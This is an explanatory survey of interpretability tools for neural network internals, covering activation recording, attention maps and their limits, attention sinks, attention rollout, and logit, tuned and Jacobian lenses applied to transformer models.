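# Visualisation tools for model internals and their use in studying emergent behaviour

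## What is recorded inside a model and how it becomes a picture

Visualisation tools for model internals are programs that record the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, and turn some of them into pictures. Researchers use them to work out how a model arrives at an answer, which the answer alone rarely reveals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the practice to Elman, who in 1991 used principal component analysis to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of an image-recognition network whose early layers detected edges and whose deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Pictures of attention followed soon after the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, was introduced in 2017.

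Much of the interest in such pictures comes from emergent behaviour, a term with two senses. In the first, a behaviour or internal structure is emergent if nobody trained the model for it directly. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined the neurons of recurrent text models by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although the models had received no supervision for these tasks. In the second sense, a behaviour is emergent if it appears abruptly as training continues or as models get larger. Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) report in *LensLapse* that only the largest of three small Pythia models learned to complete one of their test prompts with "Paris", and they call this a capability threshold. Three sizes are few for locating a threshold, but the example shows how the two senses differ. Pythia is trained to predict the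 next word, so "Paris" is emergent only in the second sense, whereas a neuron that tracks brackets could form slowly during training and be emergent only in the first.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers, a vector. In GPT-2 small, the model that serves as the standard specimen in this field, the vector has 768 numbers. It then passes through 12 layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step (normalisation) before each block, they are:

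x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of the layer's MLP)

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network inside the layer. It processes information within one position, while attention moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

An attention head, of which GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, works in two halves. For the current position i it computes a score with every position j up to and including i:

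score(i, j) = xᵢ M xⱼᵀ / √d

Here M is the head's QK matrix and d is the length of its query and key vectors, the short vectors that the head computes from the residual stream to compare positions. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head then multiplies each xⱼ by a second matrix, the OV matrix, averages the results using the attention weights, and adds this average to the residual stream at position i. The QK circuit therefore determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them.

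An MLP neuron is simpler. It multiplies the residual-stream vector by a fixed set of weights and passes the result through a non-linear function to get a single number. The MLP then scales a second fixed vector by that number and adds it to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe the first set of weights as a pattern detector and the second vector as the value that a match retrieves.

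After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, the logits split into a sum with one term for each component. Many visualisations in this field are based on that split. The model rescales the final vector before the unembedding, so the terms add up exactly only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant.

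### What one short prompt produces

GPT-2 splits the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten tokens. The table shows the number of values in part of the model's computation on this prompt. The residual stream has 25 states per position, one before the first layer and two for each of the 12 layers.

| Quantity | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 25 states × 10 positions × 768 | 192,000 |
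| Queries, keys and values of the heads | 144 heads × 10 positions × 3 × 64 | 276,480 |
| Attention weights | 144 heads × 55 pairs of positions | 7,920 |
| What each head adds to the stream | 144 heads × 10 positions × 768 | 1,105,920 |

This makes about 1.58 million numbers, not counting the MLP neurons and the vocabulary scores. With a prompt of a thousand tokens, the residual stream alone has 19.2 million numbers. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the prompt's length and reaches 72 million.

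Even when a recording is small enough to display, it can be hard to interpret. The columns of a grid of 10 by 768 coloured cells, for example, would mean very little, because the separate coordinates of such a vector have no special status. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two matrices in a row. One can rotate the vectors between them, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same output. MLP neurons are more likely to be individually meaningful, since the non-linear function acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result. The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates one by one, so a readable picture of it nearly always needs some computation first.

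### Record, reduce, draw

Every display discussed here comes out of the same three steps, and each can lose something.

Researchers record activations with hooks, which are small functions attached to chosen points in the model. Whenever the computation passes one of these points, the hook receives the activation and can store a copy. For language models, researchers mostly use two open-source libraries to do this. TransformerLens offers named hook points and a cache of every activation, and it had a major overhaul in April 2026. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that earlier versions rebuilt each model inside the library, so any difference from the original could cause bugs. Version 3.0 wraps the original model instead and covers 48 architectures. The other library, nnsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) present in *NNsight and NDIF*, lets users write ordinary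 Python that works with any internal value, and runs that code at the right moment in the model's computation. It can also run the code remotely, on models too large for the user's own machine. Its release 0.8.4 dates from November 2026.

A recording contains only the prompts and points that somebody chose, and its numbers can differ from those of the original model. Older versions of TransformerLens centred some of a model's weights on loading and merged the normalisation into neighbouring matrices, but version 3.0 does this only if the user asks. The adjustment changes the activations but not the model's predictions, so the same hook can return different values in an old notebook and a new one. Lower numerical precision can also change the results. When Okada and colleagues compressed the weights of a small Pythia model to 8-bit integers, the top word in the final layer matched the full-precision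 model's in only 52% of cells in the worst case. The recording software can introduce errors too. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, compared more than 50 models across several recording engines and found incorrect outputs from some engines other than interp-engine.

Most of the recorded numbers are lost in reduction. The simplest method is selection, such as keeping only one head, one layer, the ten most likely words, or the connections above a threshold. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) records nearly everything in the count above, plus the MLP neurons, but draws only the connections whose estimated contribution passes a cut-off. Users can move the cut-off to make the graph denser or sparser, so how simple it looks depends partly on that setting. Averaging can hide strong values, because a strongly positive and a strongly negative value cancel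 out. Projection reduces vectors to two or three dimensions, which can place distant points side by side. Decomposition rewrites an activation as a sum of parts, for instance a few features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but the sum usually doesn't fully reproduce the original. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) adds that the dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher is looking for.

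The choice of scale and colour also affects how readers interpret a picture. Cirillo and colleagues rescale the values in one of their heat maps to run from 0 to 1, a common practice that makes a faint response and a strong one look equally bright.

### The three steps in one tool

*MoEXViz* (Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows all of this for mixture-of-experts models, which most older tools cannot handle. Each layer of these models has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the three models in the tool, has 16 layers with 64 experts each and sends every token to eight experts per layer. JetMoE-8B uses two of eight and also routes its attention blocks. DeepSeek-MoE-16B uses six of 64, plus two experts that are active for every token.

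Raman and colleagues attach hooks to the routers to record which experts each token went to, the weight given to each expert, and the router's full list of scores. To compare subjects, they use five prompts from each of six domains, including code, law and biomedicine. Their main summary measure is the activation rate, the share of a domain's tokens that reached a given expert. The tool draws each domain's rates as a grid of experts, with darker cells for higher rates. Clicking a cell shows a sample of up to 40 of the tokens behind its rate, along with the total number, which is a useful and fairly rare feature. To keep the files small, Raman and colleagues average weight and activation matrices in blocks, so each cell shows the mean of a region rather than a single value.

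Two of the drawing choices could mislead readers. The OLMoE grid outlines the eight busiest experts for each domain, however evenly the tokens are spread. A scatter plot of all experts colours each point by the domain that uses that expert most, so an expert that all six domains use almost equally still gets the colour of just one.

The main observation is that legal and biomedical prompts differ in their most-used experts in the last layer: in six of eight places for OLMoE, one of two for JetMoE and two of six for DeepSeek-MoE. Raman and colleagues present this as a consistent example but say that it is not yet statistically established. Two sets of eight experts drawn at random from 64 would differ in seven places on average, and the corresponding figures for JetMoE and DeepSeek-MoE are 1.5 and about 5.4. The evidence is therefore weaker than it looks, because in all three models the two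 domains share more experts than they would by chance. Showing specialisation would also require knowing how much two batches of legal prompts differ from each other, which the tool does not report.

### Which tools are in working order

Research software ages quickly, and a tool that cannot load current models is of limited use. Vig (2019) introduced BertViz, the oldest tool in the table below, in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. Its latest change was in January 2026, according to RepoPi's *jessevig bertviz* page, a third-party activity record. A similar record, SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool* page, lists the LM Transparency Tool as inactive, with no change to the code for about a year, though Facebook's *llm-transparency-tool-demo* (2024) is still online. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) described HeadVis, a tool for attention heads, in *HeadVis*.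 Anthropic's *headvis* code carries a notice that nobody maintains it, but the website Neuronpedia hosts a working version for 37 models, which Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in June in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

| Tool | Records | Draws | Upkeep in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz | Attention weights; queries and keys for three older models | Links between tokens, for one head or for all | Changed in January, per RepoPi |
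| LM Transparency Tool | Residual stream, head outputs, attention weights, MLP neurons | Graph of the main routes to one prediction | Inactive, per SourcePulse |
| Neuronpedia | Activations at up to 34 kinds of hook point | Feature pages, computation graphs, word readouts | Active; new recording engine in August, per Lin |
| HeadVis | Attention weights and head vectors over a whole dataset | One page per attention head | Original code unmaintained; hosted version on Neuronpedia |
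| LensLapse | Residual stream at up to 38 training checkpoints | Grid of top words with a slider for training time | New |
| MoEXViz | Router choices and scores | Expert grids, routing diagrams, scatter plot | New |

*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) is a teaching tool that animates stored runs of real models for school classes and other lay audiences. Like MoEXViz, it doesn't run a model in the browser, so visitors can look only at prompts that somebody has already processed.

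### Observing and intervening

In an intervention, the researcher deliberately changes an activation and observes what happens to the output. Recording and intervening use much the same software, since a hook that can copy a value can also overwrite it. The opening example in the nnsight documentation does both within a few lines. It sets the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero, then saves the residual stream several layers later, so the saved vectors come from the altered run. NDIF, the service that runs nnsight on remote machines, uses "intervention" more broadly to mean any addition to the model's computation, and its examples begin with simply probing an activation. The narrower meaning is more useful here because testing whether an activation causes an effect requires changing it.

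Cirillo and colleagues list the usual replacements for an activation. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and interchange ablation, also known as activation patching, with the activation from a run on a different input. They regard visualisation as a source of hypotheses and intervention as the way to test them. They try both on one transformer, which classifies everyday sounds from spectrograms, images of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

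For the observation, they took the activations of layer 6 and computed which parts of the spectrogram would change them most. The resulting heat map highlighted middle-to-high frequencies at particular moments. For the intervention, they ran the model on a recording of rain, which it classified correctly, and replaced the output of one MLP with that MLP's output for a vacuum cleaner. Doing this in the first layer raised the vacuum cleaner's logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the model's answer from rain to vacuum cleaner. Replacing the MLP output in the second or third layer had the same effect. Layer 6 was not among the layers that changed the answer, so its heat map correctly shows what the layer responds to but not whether the model settles on its answer there. The test covers only one pair of recordings, and the deciding layers may differ for other sounds.

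## Attention maps and what they leave out

An attention map shows the attention weights of one or more heads on a single input. These weights were the smallest set of numbers in the count for the Eiffel Tower prompt. They also need little processing before they can be drawn, because each is between 0 and 1 and belongs to a pair of tokens.

The QK matrix M in the score formula combines two matrices, one that produces a token's query and one that produces its key. With the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix Q and their keys as the rows of a matrix K, one expression gives all the weights:

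A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Without the division by √d, where d is the length of a key vector, scores would tend to grow with d and softmax would put almost all the weight on one token. Softmax works along each row, so row i of A gives the share of token i's attention that goes to each token. The OV matrix also combines two matrices. The value matrix turns each token's vector into a value vector, and the output matrix maps the weighted sum of these value vectors back into the residual stream.

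A heat map colours the cell in row i and column j according to the weight Aᵢⱼ. In GPT-2 the upper right half stays empty, because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. BERT, a 2018 model that reads the whole text at once, fills the whole square. A line diagram instead shows the tokens in two columns and joins them with lines, which are thicker or darker for larger weights. Both drawings show A but omit the value vectors.

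### BertViz and Dodrio

BertViz draws the weights at three scales. Its head view shows the lines for the heads the user selects, one colour per head, and is most useful for questions about a particular sentence. Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". One head linked "She" strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor", and the pronouns had the same referents in the model's continuations. Vig suggests that the head may be a source of gender bias, which is plausible, but nobody switched it off to see whether the continuations changed.

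The model view is for finding heads worth a closer look. It shows a thumbnail of every head, with a row for each layer, which makes 384 thumbnails for the largest version of BERT. Vig was looking for heads that compare two sentences, and these stood out by their cross-hatched pattern.

The neuron view shows how an attention weight is computed. For a chosen token, it displays the query, all the keys, their coordinate-by-coordinate products, and the resulting weights. Vig examined a head whose attention decreases with distance. The head's queries were nearly identical for all tokens but the first, so the pattern hardly depended on the words, and a few coordinates produced most of the decrease.

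All three views show one text at a time, so a user can easily generalise too far from a striking sentence. *Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) presents a tool that first scores heads over a dataset. It draws BERT's 144 heads as a grid of circles, red for heads whose attention follows the sentiment or importance of words and blue for heads whose attention follows grammar. The grammar score measures how often a word's most-attended token is the word it grammatically depends on. In one film review, a head from the red end of the scale correctly linked "it" to "film".

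In Dodrio, the size of a circle represents an attention head's importance. By default, importance is measured as the head's largest attention weight, averaged over the dataset, so a head that always puts all its attention on a full stop would get the largest possible circle. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, every head scored close to 1, so all the circles were the same size. Dodrio also offers a gradient-based measure, which is safer.

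### AttentionViz

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows many texts at once by plotting a head's queries and keys as points in one scatter plot, using about 200 sentences, or some 10,000 points, per head. PCA, t-SNE or UMAP reduces the vectors to two or three dimensions. If all vectors had the same length, a query and a key would lie close together exactly when their dot product, and so the attention between them, was high.

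Real queries and keys differ in length and often form separate clouds, so Yeh and colleagues make two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged. They add the same vector v to every key, which changes the score q·k to q·k + q·v. The extra term is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. They also multiply all queries by a constant c and divide all keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged. After these adjustments, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averages −0.94 for BERT, −0.79 for GPT-2 and about −0.88 for two vision transformers, where −1 would be perfect. These distances are between the full vectors, and the projection distorts them further. One researcher interviewed by Yeh and colleagues asked how to know whether to trust the shapes.

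Some of the shapes have a clear meaning. Several heads in BERT's layer 3 form spirals, and colouring the points by position shows that tokens run from the start of the sentence on the outside to the end on the inside. These heads attend to neighbouring words. In the vision transformer ViT-32, which treats square patches of an image as tokens, one head arranged patches by brightness and another by hue. Heads in the earliest layers attended to the patch directly to the left, right, above or below, and heads a little deeper attended along whole rows or columns. These patterns are emergent in the sense that nobody directly trained ViT-32 to produce them. Yeh and colleagues confirmed the patterns by drawing the attention weights on the images themselves, which rules out an artefact of the projection but does not show whether the model needs these heads to classify images.

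In one ViT-32 head, every patch seemed to attend only to itself. Yeh and colleagues compared the head's query and key matrices and found a correlation of 0.94. The head had learned nearly the same projection twice, which explains the pattern from the model's weights rather than from a picture. In GPT-2, they noticed that many heads, especially in later layers, send most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is.

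### Weights and value vectors

A large weight on the first token need not mean that the token matters, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector. Suppose a head attends to three tokens as follows:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The attention map shows a bright line to the first token and a faint one to the second, but the second token contributes almost six times as much.

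Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed drawing each token's contribution to a head's output instead of its attention weight. They write the output as a sum of terms αf(x), where α is the weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the value and output matrices have been applied, and they measure the length of each term. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads give large weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors are short where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancel. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors, which reduces their contribution, while its weights show almost no relation to word frequency.

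In a translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, or with the largest contribution, and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. The error rate for fast_align, an established alignment program, was 28.4%.

Length is still an incomplete measure, since long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel out. *Contribution Weights* (2026) introduces a measure that also accounts for direction and reports that, in interventions on several models and datasets, this measure identifies critical tokens better than attention-based measures do.

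### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT and the first token in GPT-2 are attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention weight but have little effect. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, includes both properties in its definition. It reports that the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. The most conspicuous feature of most attention maps of current language models is therefore a bright first column that has little to do with the text.

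A common explanation is that softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues regard their separator result as support for this. Every later token can also attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), attention therefore transforms the first token's vector in the same way on every prompt, turning it towards a direction that an MLP then amplifies enormously. The same can happen to full stops and line breaks when heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

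Papers disagree about whether these huge activations cause the sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the amplification and argues that the amplification, not softmax, causes them. But *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that changes to the architecture can reduce the activations without removing the sinks. In one published case, the largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125 while the first token still received about 30% of the attention. Such a change is stronger evidence than the order of layers, so a simple causal link from the activations to the sinks looks doubtful.

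Sinks also seem to be useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that they keep a model from mixing its tokens too much, and that they get stronger with larger models and longer training texts. Attention weight on a sink is unavailable to other tokens, so a sink can affect the output even if it contributes nothing itself. *Contribution Weights* describes sinks as actively suppressing information, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work in which the sink carries global information that shapes the output. Deleting a sink could therefore do damage, even though it typically adds little through any one head.

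Some tools let users hide the attention sink. AttentionViz then rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, which reveals faint patterns but can exaggerate them. If a head puts a weight of 0.95 on the first token, 0.03 on one word and 0.02 on another, the rescaled display shows 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the head appear to be mainly comparing the two words.

### Deep layers and attention rollout

Even a map of contributions is hard to read in the deeper layers, because its rows and columns no longer stand for individual words. After the first layer, the residual stream at the position of "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets" may also hold information about "key". A line to that position in layer 6 shows that an attention head read the vector there, but the useful part of the vector may have come from another position.

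Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one map W and mixes it with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of each vector that the residual stream carries forward unchanged:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout estimates how much each input token contributes to each position. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the results from the first layer upwards. In a two-token text, for example, the second token might give 0.8 of its attention to the first in layer 1 and attend only to itself in layer 2. The layer 2 map would then show no line between them. Rollout would still assign the first token a share of 0.4, half of 0.8, because its information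 reached the second position in layer 1 and was carried through layer 2.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. To measure how much each word mattered, they replaced words one at a time with a blank and recorded how the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, the correlation for raw attention was 0.69, as one would expect if mixing is the problem.

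Rollout's advantage over raw attention almost vanished on a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema compared both, at the last layer of a DistilBERT trained to judge sentiment, with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout ignores value vectors and MLPs, and it assumes that every layer keeps half of the old vector. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that it would favour the first tokens in models like GPT-2, where later words are hidden. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and tested it on a question-answering dataset. Its average precision in finding the relevant text was 23%, against 74% for a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time and observes the effect on the output.

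Researchers still use rollout, mostly for images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that the map is computed without using the predicted class, so it cannot explain why the model predicted one class over another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) explicitly treats rollout as an approximation, not as the actual evolution of the hidden states.

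### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before most of this work on transformers, researchers debated in two 2019 papers whether attention weights explain a prediction at all. Both papers mainly used a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They compared the weights with gradients on text classification, question answering and inference tasks. The average rank correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 for the recurrent network and from 0.50 to 0.79 for a simpler model that processes each word separately. The difference suggests that mixing causes the low correlations here too, since a recurrent network's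 state at one word already contains much of the surrounding sentence.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested what happens to a model's output when the attention weights change and everything else stays fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. The paper also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 in classification. The divergence between the two sets of weights was frequently close to its maximum of 0.69. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception. Changing the weights did alter the output for diabetic patients, probably because a few telling words decide those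 cases.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They ran four experiments, and the table gives F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) from three of them.

| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
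|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, all equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, all equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, from recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, from adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word the same weight, the recurrent model did only slightly worse on SST, a collection of film reviews, and almost no worse on two news datasets, which they then dropped. If a model does not need attention, its attention weights cannot be expected to explain much. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative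 weights of Jain and Wallace less surprising for those patients.

The most informative test gave fixed attention weights to a small network that sees each word in isolation. The network did better with weights from the original recurrent model than with weights it learned itself, so the original's weights carry some information about which words matter. For comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. The small network did much worse with the adversary's weights than with the original's on three of the four datasets. On diabetes, this was partly because the adversary was less accurate than the original, at 0.690, but on SST and IMDb it predicted about as well as the original.

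Results from the adversaries also supported part of the original claim. With milder settings, the adversaries matched the original model's F1 scores on all four datasets, at average divergences of 0.41 to 0.51. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this is a reason for caution when looking for a single faithful explanation of a prediction. The evidence in both papers suggests that attention in these networks carried information about important words, but that a single heat map could not establish why the model made its decision.

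### Where the question stands

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) examined the same question in transformer language models with hundreds of heads. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head before the softmax. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, may have got worse in the larger one, and showed mixed effects in OPT-1.3B. The results for each LLaMA model come from only two random seeds, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed that attention rose at a distance of five tokens but tested predictions at distances of 40 to 90.

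*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines models that were told not to use a certain word. Averaged over heads, attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases, so one cannot tell from the map whether the model will obey.

Both studies rely on changes or averages across all heads, which may explain much of the trouble, since a few heads could matter while the rest obscure their effect. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) keep the heads separate. They remove tokens from example texts, measure how the output changes, and use the results to learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, then estimates each token's influence about as reliably as methods that need many removals for every new text. The attention weights therefore contain the information,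 but interventions are needed to learn which heads are informative. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images, using 1,152 separate head readings for each pair of image region and piece of generated text.

Applied work sometimes uses a simpler check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and tests it by deleting the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes. Deletion tests don't always support attention as an explanation. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that removing highly weighted tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes had a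 very large one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) combines most of these corrections. It scores a token by multiplying together the attention weight, the length of the value vector, and the change in the model's prediction when the head's output from one run replaces its output in another. If replacing a head's output doesn't change the prediction, the score is zero, even if the head's attention map looks striking.

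## Reading the middle layers as words

An attention map shows where a head collects information, but not what the vectors at those positions contain. A lens partly reveals their contents by turning a middle-layer vector into a ranked list of tokens. It applies the unembedding matrix, W_U, to the vector, usually after some correction. The model itself uses W_U only after the last layer.

### The logit lens

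The earliest of these methods makes no correction. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 as the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at one position after one layer, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding. The formula gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

Most tools draw the result as a grid, with a column for each token of the text, a row for each layer, and the top-ranked token in each cell. Each column ends in the model's actual prediction for the next token, and the cells for earlier layers show how that prediction developed. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the prediction "Paris" therefore develops in the column for "of". The column for "Tower" leads to a guess at the word after "Tower".

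The logit lens works best in late layers. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a vector near the end already resembles the final one. Earlier layers can store the same information along other directions, which the lens then decodes incorrectly. For example, a model might have two words and two-dimensional vectors, with an unembedding row of (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". If a middle layer's activation is (0, 1), the logit lens, ignoring normalisation, gives "cat" a score of 0 and "dog" a score of 1, so "dog" has a probability of 73%. But if the later layers swap the two coordinates, the final vector is (1, 0) and the model's output is "cat".

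A lens that includes the later map computes W_U M h and gives "cat" at the middle layer too. Multiplying the "cat" row by M gives (0, 1), so the direction (0, 1) represents "cat" at this layer. The logit lens grid would show "dog" changing to "cat", which would look like a change in the model's prediction even though only the coordinates had changed.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for such changes. They train a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

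tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, without changing the model. In the two-word example, M would serve as A.

Real layers also compute new things, and a lens trained to match the final output can score well by predicting the result of that computation early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Anthropic's Claude models. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. (The paper numbers layers by percentage of depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.) In the first third of the layers, the lens's matrix A was close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned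 lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the bias b, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published their main proposal, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It also puts a matrix between the activation and the unembedding, but they calculate this matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it to match the output.

Suppose one adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers, and attention can carry it to later positions. To first order, the final-layer state at position t′ changes by

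(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of every number in one vector with respect to every number in another. In the two-word example it is simply M. In a real model it differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues take an average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The average runs over all positions t, every position t′ from t onward, and a thousand 128-token prompts that resemble pretraining text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of their experiments, they measure the effect at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

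A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with its use of that concept in one context. Suppose that, in a question about legs, a nudge along a "spider" direction raises the score of "8" by 1.2 and the score of "spider" by 0.5. In three other texts, the same nudge raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 but doesn't change the score of "8". The averages are then 0.5 for "spider" and 0.3 for "8". Averaging shrinks the effects that depend on the question and preserves the tendency to say the concept's name. It doesn't take many texts, since in tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a J-lens computed from ten prompts already did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

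Counting later positions also matters. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, so a lens limited to the next word is unlikely to show it. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

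A derivative and a trained map can give different results. Suppose the activation at one position contains a number *a*, the activation at another contains a number *b*, the two numbers are always equal in ordinary text, and the output depends only on *b*. A map trained to predict the output from the first position will give *a* full weight, because *a* predicts the output perfectly, but the derivative of the output with respect to *a* is zero. However, when inputs follow a normal distribution, the average derivative of a function equals the slope of its best linear fit, a result known as Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses an argument of this type to explain why an averaged Jacobian can approximate the best linear readout, and works out how much non-normal activations and non-linear layers make the two differ.

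On the Mars prompt, the three lenses gave these top-ranked tokens:

| Lens | Top tokens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onward |
| J-lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

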